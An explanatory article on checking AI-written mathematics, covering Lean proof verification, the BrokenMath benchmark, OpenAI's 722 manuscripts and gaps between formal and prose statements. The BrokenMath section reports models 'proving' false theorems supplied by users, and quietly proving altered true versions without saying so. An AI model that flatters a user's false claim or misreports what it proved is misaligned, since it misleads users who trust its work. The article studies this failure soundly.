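Let k be the smallest positive exponent for which 2ᵏ leaves remainder 1 when divided by 9677. The first row implies that k divides 9676. If k were smaller than 9676, it would also divide 4838, 236 or 164, and one of the other rows would show a 1. So k is 9676, and the powers of 2 from 2¹ to 2⁹⁶⁷⁶ all leave different remainders. There are 9676 of these remainders, so they include every number from 1 to 9676. Since 9677 is odd, it shares no factor greater than 1 with any power of 2, and therefore none with any of these remainders, so no number from 2 to 9676 divides it.

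Squaring repeatedly and keeping only the remainder at each step reduces the work of computing 2⁹⁶⁷⁶ to 13 squarings and a few doublings. For a number as small as 9677 this saves little or nothing over 25 divisions, but for a 100-digit number each power takes only about 330 squarings. Finding the certificate is the hard part, since it requires factorising n − 1. A user could ask a model that claims a large number is prime to supply a certificate, then check it without trusting the model.

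### How Lean checks a proof

Lean is a programming language in which people write mathematical statements and proofs as code. A small core program, the kernel, checks that each step follows from the rules of logic and from results already proved. The claim about 9677 and its proof fit on one line:

`example : Nat.Prime 9677 := by norm_num`

The part before ":=" states that 9677 is prime, using the definition in Mathlib, Lean's library of mathematics. The part after it calls norm_num, a program that looks for a proof. It rules out possible smallest factors in order until their squares exceed 9677 and writes out each step for the kernel to check. If a bug made norm_num skip a necessary step, the kernel would reject the proof. Mathlib also contains the theorem behind the certificate, so a user could prove the statement from the certificate instead. The line would produce an error with 9685 in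 place of 9677, because 9685 = 13 × 745.

The same check works on proofs that language models write. If a model invents a step that doesn't follow, the kernel rejects it. Lean does let a writer leave a gap with the keyword "sorry" or add an extra axiom, but it can list both, so a reader can look for them.

### How often models "prove" false theorems

When models write proofs in ordinary prose, no kernel checks them. In *BrokenMath*, Petrov, Dekoninck and Vechev (2025) measured how often models produce a proof of something false. They started with more than 600 problems from 2025 mathematics competitions. GPT-5-mini used each problem's solution to turn the problem into a plausible but false theorem, and a former International Mathematical Olympiad medallist revised or discarded the results. For example, a problem that asked for a proof that a certain polynomial has a nonreal root was changed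 to ask for a proof that it has none.

This left 504 false theorems. A model passed if it noticed that the theorem was false or proved the true version. The researchers judged this by a majority vote of three judgments by GPT-5-mini, which agreed with human labels 95% of the time. They also tested the models on the original problems. The table gives percentages for five of the ten models. The last two columns cover only problems that ask for a proof, split by whether the model could solve the original.

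| Model | "Proved" the false theorem | Solved the original | False proofs where it solved the original | False proofs where it did not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 29.0 | 58.2 | 21.5 | 47.7 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 33.7 | 47.4 | 42.4 | 43.2 |
| o4-mini | 46.6 | 43.8 | 37.1 | 62.5 |
| Qwen3-235B | 65.1 | 37.6 | 55.6 | 83.5 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 70.2 | 48.4 | 57.3 | 70.9 |

Petrov and colleagues call these false proofs sycophancy. Some may occur simply because a model that can't solve a problem also fails to notice that the altered version is false. But even when GPT-5 could prove the true version of a theorem, it "proved" the false version 21.5% of the time. In these proofs, the model gives false support for a conclusion the user supplied.

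The models did worse when the false theorem appeared to be their own. The researchers asked a model for a new theorem, replaced its reply with a false theorem, and then asked it for a proof. The rate of false proofs rose by up to 15.6 percentage points. This fits Tsui's finding that models correct their own errors less readily than a user's.

Telling the models to check the statement first helped, especially with DeepSeek-V3.1, whose rate fell by 34.1 points. But much of the improvement came from models that proved the true theorem without mentioning that they had changed the statement, so a user could still believe the false one. Fine-tuning Qwen3-4B on good responses lowered its rate only from 55.6% to 51.0%. Choosing among 16 answers by the model's stated confidence made little difference.

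These figures describe models from 2025, and competition problems are easier than research. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) describes a successor called BrokenArXiv, which alters statements from the abstracts of recent research papers and asks models to prove the false versions. *Euston* (2026) warns that a model that rejects every statement can get a perfect score on a test made up only of false ones. BrokenMath would expose such a model because it also scores models on the original problems.

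A false theorem has no valid Lean proof, so requiring a Lean proof would prevent every failure that BrokenMath counts, provided someone has translated the theorem into Lean correctly. *Beyond Benchmarks* describes a test of Lean proofs in which a language model translates the statements and a human expert checks each translation.

### Experts check a proof about primitive sets

The proof about primitive sets that an amateur obtained from ChatGPT in April 2026 shows what checking by people involves. Every primitive set has a score, called the Erdős sum, which adds up

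1 / (a ln a)

over the numbers a in the set. Paul Erdős conjectured that if all the numbers in a set are large, the highest possible score approaches exactly 1. Jared Lichtman of Stanford University had proved a related conjecture of Erdős's in his doctoral thesis but got stuck on this one.

Liam Price, who is 23 and has no advanced training in mathematics, gave the problem to GPT-5.4 Pro in a single prompt without knowing its history. According to Scientific American, he could tell only that the reply looked right. He sent it to Kevin Barreto, an undergraduate at Cambridge, who recognised its importance and alerted experts. Lichtman described the raw proof as "quite poor" and said that an expert had to work out what it meant. Lichtman and Terence Tao of the University of California, Los Angeles, then shortened it to bring out the main idea. Earlier attempts had all begun with the same standard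 steps, but ChatGPT used a formula familiar from related areas that nobody had applied to this problem.

This worked because the problem had attracted specialists who wanted to read the answer. Any given problem has few such specialists, and they could not give hundreds of proofs the same attention at once.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, which it had given about 4,000 problems. The manuscripts are grouped into 372 families of related results. In *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*, OpenAI describes Lean versions of "many of the proofs" and promises more. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) puts the share with a complete Lean proof at 42%. Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) gave about the same figure for the main results in late November.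 If each family has one main result, roughly 156 of the 372 main results have a complete Lean proof.

OpenAI acknowledged that some of the results without a Lean proof could contain errors, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. It promised to correct any errors quickly and keep the earlier versions public. In August, OpenAI had instead formalised the proofs in its *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* and taken responsibility for their correctness.

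OpenAI withdrew the first manuscripts within a day of releasing them. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that one contained a sign error that invalidated its argument, and that two others depended on the faulty construction. None of the three had a Lean proof, according to Mowshowitz's *New Math from OpenAI*. OpenAI also revised 14 other manuscripts. It says its own audit found the problems, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*, but Infobae credits experts with detecting the error behind the withdrawals.

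Together these make up about 2.4% of the manuscripts, counting only the faults people had found. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects most of the results to be correct or repairable, but some proofs to contain errors, possibly serious ones. He is most concerned about the proofs without Lean versions. The withdrawals also show how an error can spread, and other manuscripts in the collection depend on one another in the same way. Leech and colleagues note that a claimed result on whether equations have solutions in fractions relies on two other new results that nobody had confirmed.

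Readers disagree about the quality of the writing. Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI slop, while Hector Pasten of the Pontifical Catholic University of Chile found that those he looked at cited other work better. Poor writing makes errors in a proof harder to find, but it doesn't make the proof wrong, as the one about primitive sets shows.

Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems that the model failed to solve. If OpenAI included the failed attempts that the model had presented as proofs, readers could see how often it wrongly claims success. The prompt may have encouraged such claims, because it told the model to resolve each problem and give a full solution even if the problem was open. But unlike BrokenMath's prompts, it allowed the model to disprove a statement, and 78 of the 372 results are counterexamples.

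One of the manuscript's most important claims is that the Riemann zeta function, whose zeros determine how regularly the primes are spaced, has no zeros with real part above 7/8. The number of primes below x would then differ from its predicted value by roughly x^(7/8) at most. This result has a Lean proof, and someone outside OpenAI has repeated the check. The formal statement is nine lines long and uses Mathlib's definition of the zeta function, so Leech and colleagues think it is unlikely to mean something different from the manuscript's claim.

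### When the formal statement differs from the prose

Longer formal statements are more likely to differ from the problems they are meant to express. When Leech and colleagues wrote on 10 October, nobody had confirmed that the formal statements in the collection matched the original problems. Lean cannot confirm a match, because it checks only what someone has written in its language.

A small slip in translating a claim into Lean can turn a false claim into a true one. ChatGPT told Stoughton that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 3. The correct translation, which is false, is that beyond any limit there is a number n such that n is prime *and* n + 3 is prime. Suppose a model instead wrote that beyond any limit there is a number n such that *if* n is prime, then n + 3 is prime. Every composite n satisfies this condition, so the statement is true and Lean would accept a proof of it.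 A reader who saw only that the check had succeeded might think Lean had confirmed ChatGPT's claim.

Even if the formal theorem is the right one, the written proof may be wrong. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, gave GPT-6 Astra a faulty proof that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The proof factorised the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², but the correct factorisation is (x − 1)²(x + 1). At x = 0 the false version gives −1 instead of 1. They asked the model to write this argument in Lean, and it found the correct roots and produced a valid proof, so a successful check would not have revealed that the original was wrong.

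They found similar differences in a much larger proof. In September 2026 OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, which asks whether the equations of fluid motion can break down, and published both a paper and a Lean version. At one point the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives of a function. The closest Lean result is weaker because it needs five, and its proof uses a different argument. Elsewhere, the Lean version differs from the paper in both the bound and its proof.

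Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the paper is wrong. Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*, and OpenAI said its models may have produced two different proofs. So even if the main theorem is true, a mathematician who cites an intermediate result from the paper may be relying on something Lean never checked.

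Bastounis and colleagues also prove that faithfully translating mathematical prose is, in general, harder than the halting problem. Like the proofs that hallucination is inevitable, this result concerns all possible texts. An expert can still compare one paper with its Lean version, as Bastounis and colleagues did.

Such comparisons may become the slowest part of checking. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, estimates that formalising OpenAI's 166-page paper by hand would take 132,800 hours of work, assuming a research page takes 20 times as much effort as an undergraduate textbook page. OpenAI's system took 17 hours. The estimate is rough, but even if it is ten times too high, producing a Lean proof has become far quicker than having experts read one.

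### Claims that Lean cannot check

A correct proof does not show that a result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI manager announced that GPT-5 had found solutions to ten unsolved Erdős problems. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had only found existing papers. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that listed the problems as open, explained that "open" meant only that he did not know of a solution. Lean could have verified all of the proofs without revealing that they were already published.

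Outside mathematics, a formal proof depends on assumptions that Lean cannot test. If someone enters a false birthday for Kalai as an assumption, Lean will correctly derive a false age from it. Cook points out that formal methods can also verify that a set of security policies is consistent. Someone still has to inspect a company's computers to find out whether they enforce those policies.
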